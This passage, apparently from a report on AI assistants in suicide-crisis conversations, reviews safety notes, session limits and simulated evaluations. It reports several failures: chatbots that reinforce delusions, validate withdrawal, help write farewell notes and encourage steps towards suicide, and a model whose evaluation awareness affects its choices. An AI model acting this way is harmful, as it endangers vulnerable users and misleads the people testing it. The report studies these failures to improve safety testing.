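OpenAI also scored the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. An average of 4.34 could mean that about a third of the notes were perfect and the rest had small flaws. It could also mean that five in six were perfect and one in six got the lowest score, if the scale starts at 1, which would be much worse for the people those notes describe.

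A wrong note can make an assistant too cautious or not cautious enough. If a note attributes a fictional character's suicidal thoughts to the novelist, the assistant may treat the novelist as a danger to herself for days. The assistant may also be less careful while a person is still at risk if a note records that a friend has taken away the person's medicines when the friend has only promised to. A note should therefore record what the person wrote and when, and mark anything unconfirmed.

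Notes should not come straight from classifier flags either. Anthropic's classifier is designed to flag even fiction about suicide, which is reasonable when a flag only displays a banner. But because suicide risk is rare, most flags are false alarms, and most notes based on them would be about people who were not at risk. The model also needs guidance on how to use a note, since Goel and colleagues found that a risk label without a response protocol made some models' replies worse.

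OpenAI found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. That is reassuring for most users, but it doesn't show how the summaries affect someone who was in a crisis last week and returns with an ordinary question.

### Break reminders and session limits

Break reminders and session limits are based on elapsed time, regardless of what the person has written. In 2025, OpenAI added gentle break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, but its announcement included no evidence that people stop, sleep or talk to someone else after seeing one.

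Many US states now require companion chatbots to give some kind of reminder. In *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) count 12 states with companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* lists reminder intervals for 11 states. The usual interval is three hours, but Connecticut and Washington require hourly reminders for minors.

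Most of these reminders do not suggest a break. New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires a notice, at least every three hours, that the user is not communicating with a human. The lawmaker Alex Bores, quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025), hoped the notices would interrupt users' growing emotional attachment to a chatbot. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* reports that California and Oregon add a prompt for minors to take a break, while Washington's hourly notice does not include one.

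No trial appears to have tested whether either kind of reminder affects suicide risk. Three hours is also too long an interval for a suicidal crisis, because the worst could pass before the first reminder arrives. An earlier reminder could make a lonely person feel worse if it only states that no human is there. It would be more useful with a button that connects them to someone.

Adam's Law repeals California's three-hour break reminder for minors, as Eichen and Leong explain, and replaces it with stricter limits. From July 1, 2027, a child's account must by default limit use to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits, according to the text published by GovBuddy. The repeal seems to take effect on January 1, which would leave California without either rule for six months. OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws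 restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026).

In February 2023, Microsoft set a much stricter cap on Bing chats of five exchanges per session and 50 a day (Microsoft, *The new Bing & Edge*). It also cleared the context at the end of each session. By March 8, it had raised the cap to ten exchanges per session and 120 a day, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023).

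The cap was reasonable for a search tool, since most users found their answer within five exchanges. In a suicidal crisis, clearing the context would also delete the person's disclosure, so if they started again, the assistant would have no record that they were in danger.

Ending the conversation also takes away whatever support it was giving. Morrin compares an abrupt stop to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. In psychotherapy, imposed endings are associated with poorer outcomes, and crisis-line research suggests that unplanned disconnections can interrupt de-escalation. Morrin acknowledges that this doesn't prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. Under Anthropic's published crisis protocol, Claude should similarly remain supportive while encouraging the person to contact other people.

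On the other hand, nobody has shown that hours of chatting with an assistant help someone through a suicidal crisis, and those hours may keep them from sleeping or calling a friend. A time limit may well be good for a teenager on an ordinary evening. If there are recent signs of suicidal risk when the time runs out, the assistant should use the end of the session to connect the teenager with a person. The time-limit provision in Adam's Law makes no exception for a crisis, but another provision requires a crisis referral. A company could comply with both by letting the teenager reach a counselor after the ordinary chat closes.

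### A three-hour conversation

The following example combines a safety summary with scheduled re-checks. This proposal is based on the evidence, but nobody has tested it as a protocol. Marta is a fictional adult who has lost her job and begins by asking about her final paycheck.

| Time | What happens | What the record adds | What the assistant says or does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:20 | Marta writes that she has been thinking about killing herself. Asked directly, she says she won't act tonight. | "Reports thoughts of killing herself. Says no intent tonight." | "I'm glad you told me. Is anyone near you this evening?" It also gives a crisis number. |
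| 0:40 | They finish a short safety plan. Her neighbor Owen will look after a box with her medicines in it. | "Has a copy of her safety plan. Owen to collect the medicine box, not yet confirmed." | "Will you tell me when Owen has been?" |
| 1:00 | Marta writes that Owen has the box, then asks for help with a cover letter. | "Says Owen has the box. Has changed the subject." | "Let's work on the letter. I may ask how you're doing a bit later." |
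| 1:45 | They finish a draft. Marta says the thoughts are weaker and she still has no intent. | "Says thoughts are weaker. No intent." | "Are you still having thoughts of suicide?" After her answer, it goes back to the letter. |
| 2:30 | Marta asks for a quick text asking Owen to leave the box outside her door tonight. | "Has asked for the box back. Reason unknown." | It asks about suicide before writing anything. |

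The last request mentions a neighbor and a box but not suicide or medicines, so a filter that checked only that message would detect no risk. The record links the box to the user's earlier disclosure of suicidal thoughts. The assistant could write, "I can help you text Owen. He has that box because of the suicidal thoughts you told me about, so I'd like to ask first. Are you thinking about killing yourself tonight?"

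Marta may have an innocent reason, such as a regular medicine she takes at bedtime. If so, the assistant can help her ask Owen to bring only tonight's dose and keep the rest. If she says she is thinking of acting, the assistant should not write the text she asked for. It should give her the emergency number and the crisis line, and help her ask Owen to leave the box at his place and come and sit with her.

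Marta may also say that she is fine and just wants her things back. The assistant can accept that she is annoyed, still decline to write that message tonight, and offer to help her ask Owen for a chat. She can still text him herself, so the refusal does her little harm if she is telling the truth.

The other measures would have done less at this point. Five turns of closer monitoring after the disclosure would have ended long ago by now. A one-hour limit that cleared the context would have deleted the plan, and a three-hour reminder would still be half an hour away. Repeated instructions might have worked, but only if the model made the connection with the box on its own.

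When Marta changes the subject at 1:00, the assistant should stay cautious but show it differently. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts representing 13- to 17-year-olds and found that it held firm when testers tried to change the subject after signaling a crisis. That response is right for someone who has just stated an intent to act. But Marta has denied intent, made a safety plan and given up the box, so the assistant can give her letter its full attention while keeping the record of her risk in mind.

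### When caution should end

The assistant can ask less often once Marta says the thoughts are easing. After 1:45, it needs to ask again only if something changes or she is about to leave. It should stay cautious about the box at least until the next day, because a strong desire to die can outlast intent by many hours. A reasonable default would be to delete the record 24 hours after the last sign of risk. The request at 2:30 would restart the 24 hours if Marta said she was thinking of acting or gave no reason, but not if she only needed her bedtime dose.

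Different people should make these decisions. Clinicians who advise the company should set the expiry rule, and the model should be able to add dated entries but not extend the deadline or declare Marta safe. Marta and Owen, not the assistant, decide when the box comes back, preferably in the daytime and with advice from her doctor or pharmacist.

Marta should also be able to read the record and correct it. Whether she may delete it during the crisis is harder to decide. Deleting it could remove the safeguard just before she asks for the box, but refusing would mean the company keeps an intimate note against her wishes. One compromise is to let people turn safety summaries off in advance, when they are calm, but to keep an existing note until it expires, with any correction beside the original entry. Some people will find even 24 hours too long.

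A day is too short for some people, such as someone who left a psychiatric hospital last week. They could choose a longer period, perhaps together with a clinician. The default should stay short because a note creates a privacy risk. A short note that someone has thought about suicide is easier to search, leak or demand in a lawsuit than the same words scattered through a 200-turn chat. The company should not use notes for advertising or general personalization, or enroll anyone in Trusted Contact because of one.

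Adam's Law, in California, turns off a chatbot's memory of past conversations by default for children but exempts information needed for the child's safety. It also requires companies to keep, for at least three years, some conversations that indicate a risk of self-harm, for example after they have notified a parent of an imminent threat (text at GovBuddy). A company can comply with both requirements by storing the legal record where the assistant can't use it. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a New York law signed in October 2026 that restricts the use of something a child confided the day before. Such a law needs a safety exception as clear as California's, or a company may decide that the law requires its assistant to forget a disclosure overnight.

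Keeping a note too long can harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose Marta has a new job three weeks later and asks how to pack her medicines for a flight. If the assistant asks whether she is suicidal, she learns that one bad evening still determines how it treats her. Morrin warns that intrusive or rigid safety measures can drive users away, and Marta might reasonably decide to say nothing the next time she has suicidal thoughts. The note should be gone by the time she asks about the flight, and the assistant should just help her pack the medicines.

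## Testing assistants for crisis conversations

A company that adds safety summaries or scheduled re-checks to its assistant needs to know whether they work before someone in danger depends on them. Testing new replies on people in a crisis would be reckless, so most tests use simulated people. These tests can show how an assistant tends to reply, but not whether its replies keep anyone safe.

### How a simulated test works

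VERA-MH, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, is a good example. Belli and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Clinicians choose the mix of suicide risk among 100 fictional people, or personas. Thirty are at high risk, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at none. Each persona also has an age, a history and a way of disclosing suicidal thoughts.
2. A language model plays the persona, and the assistant replies, for up to 30 turns.
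3. A second language model, the judge, answers up to 35 questions about the conversation, most of them yes or no.
4. Software combines the ratings from all the conversations.

A persona with high risk and low disclosure might complain about work for ten turns, remark that it will all be over soon, and admit to suicidal thoughts only if the assistant asks directly. An assistant that kept offering tips on managing a difficult boss would fail the test.

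The judge rates whether the assistant notices possible risk, asks about it, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation and stays within the limits of an AI. In each of these five areas, the judge checks for the most serious failures first and stops at the first one it finds, so good replies can't offset a dangerous one. But a developer therefore learns of only one failure in each area and may find the next only after fixing the first.

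Belli and colleagues' early simulated users were not believable. They wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, described their state of mind between asterisks and thanked the chatbot profusely. The researchers then told the model playing each user to write in the persona's style and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful. Many simulated users now leave in apparent frustration, which seems more realistic.

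### Whether the judge agrees with clinicians

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, by Bentley, Belli and colleagues, six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations. Three of them rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot had written the replies. All three chose the same rating in 336 of 450 cases (75%).

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers used a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The clinicians scored 0.77 with one another, and the judge scored 0.81 against the rating that most of them chose. The higher score doesn't show that the judge is better than a clinician, because a majority rating is less affected by individual quirks and so is easier to match than a single clinician's rating.

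The result supports using a language model to apply this rubric, a task that would take clinicians far too long. It is weaker evidence that the rubric rewards the right behavior. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health and had trained on the rubric before using it. They gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. The study tested an earlier version of VERA-MH with only ten personas.

Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations per persona, which gives 180 conversations with at-risk personas. If an assistant made no serious mistakes in any of them, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. At that rate, it would fail about 20,000 of the 1.2 million weekly ChatGPT users in their estimate. The ten personas without risk account for only 20 conversations, too few to measure false alarms well.

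### Tests of subtler harm

Replies that sound supportive may also harm suicidal people, even when no single reply breaks a safety rule. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, give the example of a depressed user who expresses hopelessness. The chatbot calls the user's withdrawal understandable, and the user feels understood and withdraws further.

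Researchers built a test called SIM-VAIL to look for risky patterns in chatbots' replies. They created 30 simulated users by pairing each of five vulnerabilities, including depression and psychosis, with each of six things a user might want, such as reassurance or permission to do something risky. Each simulated user had three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810. A judge scored every reply on 13 kinds of risk, including poor responses to self-harm. The work appeared in *Nature Medicine* on August 7, 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

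Concerning behavior tended to increase over the course of conversations. Overall, it was most severe with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and intermediate with depressed users. Concerning replies were particularly likely when a depressed user presented their suffering as admirable or as part of their identity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score and Grok 4 the highest. Newer models have since replaced most of the nine tested.

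As with Cheng and colleagues' simulated patients, the increase doesn't show that length alone made the chatbots less safe, because the model playing the user was probing for failures and could end the conversation once it had obtained one.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also found that reducing one risk could make another worse. In Goel and colleagues' study, a risk label similarly made one model more attentive but less accurate. A single safety score could hide these trade-offs.

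Mpathic, a Seattle company, had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, trained psychologists converse with the chatbots. A psychologist can improvise a hesitation or a half-truth that a language model playing the user might never produce, but human role plays are slower and harder to repeat exactly than simulated ones.

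Of the six models Mpathic tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness, while GPT-5.2 stood out for avoiding harmful replies. The models handled explicit statements of risk better than hints. GeekWire reports that they generally avoided harm but consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. Mpathic earns money by advising the leading AI companies on these conversations, so it has a commercial interest in finding both that models have improved and that they still fall short.

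### Transluce and the farewell notes

The largest test is from Transluce, the nonprofit whose simulations appeared in earlier sections. Its own account, published on August 31, 2026, describes more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 versions of AI models released between May 2024 and July 2026. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviors that automated judges scored. Seven of the behaviors have well-understood effects on people in a crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

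Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than older models did. They reinforced delusions and mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

Most of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the person's situation as a task. Recent models still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the story was about the user. In a few conversations, they helped write farewell notes to loved ones. Axios reports that helpful and harmful behavior increasingly occurred in the same reply, so a model might urge someone to seek support and then supply the text they had asked for.

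Writing requests are hard to score because the same request can be harmless or a sign of suicidal distress. A novelist needs to write about suicide, and a person dying of an illness may want help with a letter to their children. A good test would pair each request with two conversation histories, one with signs of suicidal distress and one without. The assistant should ask about suicide in the first case and help with the writing in the second. Testing only the first case would also reward a model that refuses both.

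### Companion chatbots at two stages of a crisis

People also confide in companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) compared the public versions of Replika and three Character.AI characters with those of four general assistants. Most of the researchers work for Singapore's media and technology regulator.

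Each of the six personas, who ranged from a teenage boy to an elderly person, had two versions, one with passive suicidal thoughts and one with an explicit plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960 conversations. The judge counted "red flags" such as validating harmful beliefs, discouraging human contact or moving the person closer to acting. A red flag counted even if the same reply included a crisis number.

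| Chatbot | Average red flags per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Companion apps | 12.0 to 17.4 | 58% to 95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65% to 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not listed here | 28% to 43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10% to 23% (both models) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10% to 23% (both models) |

The companion apps did badly at both stages. They glorified suicide, encouraged steps towards it or gave harmful information more often when the persona had a plan, even though a stated plan calls for a more protective response. The type of product can't be the whole explanation, because the general assistants differed widely from one another, and Grok 4.3 did about as badly as the companion apps.

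Liao and colleagues describe the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 as isolated, which seems generous when at least one conversation in ten had five or more red flags. The count may be too high or too low, since six experts checked the definitions of the flags but not how the judge applied them. One of the Character.AI characters was a deliberately hostile "Bully Cheerleader", so the companion results don't represent the average character that users choose.

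### How long the tests run

None of these tests comes close to the length of a conversation that lasts all evening.

| Test | Who plays the user | Conversations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERA-MH, recommended settings | A language model | 200 | Up to 30 turns |
| SIM-VAIL | A language model | 810 | Up to 10 messages and 10 replies |
| Mpathic's suicide test | Trained psychologists | 300 | 10 to 15 turns |
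| Transluce | A language model | Over 50,000 | About 20 messages on average |
| Companion chatbot study | A language model | 960 | 20 turns |

The Transluce average is its roughly one million messages divided by the number of conversations. Some researchers count a message and its reply as one turn. Even on that count, the longest VERA-MH conversation would have 60 messages, while Kalinich and colleagues found that detection of suicidal ideation declined over 200 turns.

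Liao and colleagues chose 20 turns because most of their pilot conversations had "converged" by about turn 15. Their simulated users may have run out of things to write, but a real person's suicidal intent can rise two hours into a conversation about something else. VERA-MH also evaluates each conversation separately, so it can't test whether an assistant uses a safety summary well the next day. Developers could place the same simulated crisis after 200 turns of ordinary conversation, or in a new session the next morning, and compare the replies.

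### What companies report about their own models

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safety tests. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported some regressions in replies to people discussing suicide and self-harm. It largely dealt with these regressions by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, its consumer site.

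Adding instructions to a system prompt is quicker than retraining a model, but it protects only people who use a product with those instructions. Another company's app could run the same model without them. A system prompt may also lose influence as a conversation grows, so Anthropic would need to test the instructions late in long conversations as well as at the start.

Later cards describe little overall change in long conversations. Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests of harmful requests, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 performed similarly to Opus 4.8. In conversations about reducing harm, Opus 5's replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than they should have been. These results cover many subjects, so they don't show how well the models handle self-harm in particular. A multi-turn score also means little without the number of turns, since a test could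 run for five turns or 200.

Transluce, an outside group, used special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to compare their consumer apps with the programming interfaces that most researchers use. Apart from displaying crisis banners, the apps were not generally safer. This is compatible with Anthropic's account, because a new instruction can fix one fault without improving all 14 behaviors. But a company shouldn't dismiss a bad result just because researchers tested its model without the app.

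A model may also recognize that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema points out that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 reports signs of this in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In those transcripts, the model's internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The audit wasn't specifically about suicide, and cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little information about how much the model's behavior changed or in which direction.

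If a model is more careful with an obviously artificial patient, a simulated crisis will make it look safer than it is. Developers can check for this by comparing its replies to simulated users with its replies to real users who have agreed to share their conversations, matching the conversations for subject and severity.

### Simulation against real use

Slingshot AI made this kind of comparison for its own chatbot, Ash. Stamatis and colleagues audited 20,000 real conversations and also ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published sets of test prompts.

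In one set of test prompts, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of those about suicide and self-harm. When the researchers added "This is for a presentation", the rate rose to 10%. GPT-5's rate barely changed, from 12% to 13%. Across the whole set, which also covered eating disorders and substance use, Ash's rate was 6.2%, and the general models' rates were between 18% and 52%. Almost every model scored nearly perfectly on two of the other sets, so they could no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

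Failures in real use appeared to be much rarer, with only three conversations in which both of Ash's safeguards failed. How rare that is depends on the denominator:

- Three of all 20,000 conversations is 0.015%.
- Three of the 800 that a language model flagged for possible risk is 0.38%, the figure that Stamatis and colleagues emphasize.
- Three of the 536 left after removing those that clinicians judged harmless is 0.56%.

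The last figure is the most useful of the three because an assistant can fail to respond to a risk only when one exists. It is calculated as if all 456 conversations that Ash's classifier caught involved a real risk, but clinicians did not check this.

Clinicians also reviewed 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had rated them. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury, and Ash gave crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues calculate that failures probably affect no more than 0.5% of all conversations. But with only six cases, the failure rate among people at risk could still be as high as 46%. Showing with similar confidence that this rate is below 1% would take about 300 such cases without a failure, and clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find them.

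The test prompts also checked whether a chatbot would produce harmful content, while the audit checked whether a person at risk received crisis resources. A reply containing both a hotline number and a farewell note would fail the first check and pass the second, so the lower failure rate in real use doesn't prove that test sets exaggerate danger. Researchers also write prompts to provoke failures, unlike most users, which may explain part of the difference.

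Each approach has weaknesses that the others partly make up for. Simulations can repeat a rare and dangerous situation hundreds of times, but they include only what their designers write or language models generate. Designers probably wouldn't have invented the private code of colors that one Ash user had for self-harm. Human role plays are less predictable but too expensive to run after every update. Audits examine real conversations, but they can't show how the same person would have responded to a different reply, and they require companies to let outsiders read some very private conversations.

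### From a good reply to a good outcome

One of the three failures in the Ash audit shows why the quality of a reply is an uncertain guide to how the user will fare. Ash talked with a user about an urge to self-harm and gave no crisis resources, but the user later left feedback that the urge had gone away. It still makes sense to count the omission as a failure, because the next person might not feel better.

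An assistant can ask about suicide, respond warmly and give the right crisis line number, and the person may still close the app without calling. Suppose an assistant makes a good referral to 90 of every 100 people at risk, and one in ten of those 90 follows it. Nine people reach help. Raising the share of good referrals to 99% would bring that to about ten, while getting one in five people to follow them would bring it to 18. Most tests only measure how often the assistant makes a good referral, so they can't detect an increase in how many people follow it.

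Even contacting a helpline or a friend is only a step towards preventing an attempt, because the helpline may be busy or the friend may respond badly. Measuring an earlier step can also mislead. In the Dutch helpline trial, the tailored messages would have looked like a success if only people's intention to get in touch had been measured.

### A trial that would measure outcomes

A trial could test whether an assistant that carries out parts of a brief intervention prevents more suicide attempts than one that gives a good standard crisis response. It would enroll adults who have had suicidal thoughts in the past month and already use an assistant. The company that runs the assistant could show them an invitation, but an independent research team should obtain their consent when they are not in crisis.

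The researchers would randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same assistant. Both would ask about suicide, offer crisis services and respond to emergencies, so nobody would receive a deliberately poor reply. One version would also help people make a safety plan and store lethal means more safely, ask what is stopping them from contacting someone, and return to the subject later. Since both groups would use the same model, an update during the trial would affect them equally, and the researchers would record every model version.

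A smaller third group could make the same plan by chat with a trained counselor. Comparing this group with the assistant's group would help show how much the effect depends on having a human counselor.

The main outcome should be suicide attempts within six months, including interrupted and aborted ones. Interviewers who don't know which version a person used would ask about attempts, and hospital records would provide a second source. Both groups should have the same number of interviews, to avoid the uneven reporting that may have affected the WHO trial. There should be few interviews, because a caring call from a researcher may help people in both groups and shrink the difference between them.

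Other outcomes would show how the assistant helped or harmed people. Researchers could ask whether people used their plan, moved lethal means out of reach or contacted another person during a crisis. They should also measure lost sleep, time spent with the assistant and contact with friends, because the company would need to know if attempts fell slightly while people became much more isolated.

The number of participants a trial needs depends on how common the outcome is. The table assumes an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, with nobody dropping out. For both attempts and deaths, it uses the odds ratio of 0.72 that Homan and colleagues found for attempts. The starting rates are illustrative.

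| Outcome | Standard response | Added intervention | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a human helper within a day | 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| Severity of suicidal ideation | Average score | 0.2 standard deviations lower | About 390 |
| Suicide attempt, people at high risk | 15% | 11.3% | About 1,290 |
| Suicide attempt, people at lower risk | 5% | 3.7% | About 3,570 |
| Death by suicide | 0.10% | 0.072% | About 172,000 |

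Studies of rare outcomes need so many people because most participants would not have the outcome under either version. With 3,570 people in each group and a death rate of 0.1%, researchers would expect three or four deaths in one group and two or three in the other. Chance could easily reverse that difference. Researchers should still report every death, but an absence of deaths would not show that the assistant was safe.

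If 30% of participants dropped out, the trial of people at lower risk would have to enroll about 10,200. That would be large for suicide research but small compared with a popular assistant's user base. If 1% of the 1.2 million people a week in the ChatGPT estimate took part, the trial would have 12,000 participants. People who agreed might be less isolated or more willing to seek help than those who refused, so the researchers should compare the two groups as far as privacy allows.

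A trial would need much stronger safeguards than an ordinary product test. Clinicians should be on call throughout the trial, and participants should agree beforehand to a plan for contacting them if they are in immediate danger. An independent board should see the results as they come in and have the power to stop the trial. Participants must be able to leave without losing access to the assistant or to crisis services. Teenagers would need a separate trial, with rules for involving a parent or another safe adult.

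A sensible first stage would enroll a few hundred people and measure whether they reach help, whether their suicidal thoughts ease and whether the safeguards work. The full trial would follow only if that stage raised no serious concern. An outside team should hold the data and publish the result whatever it is, because a company that found no benefit would have a reason not to publish. Several companies could also agree to define suicide attempts and record deaths in the same way, so that researchers could eventually combine their trials to study deaths.
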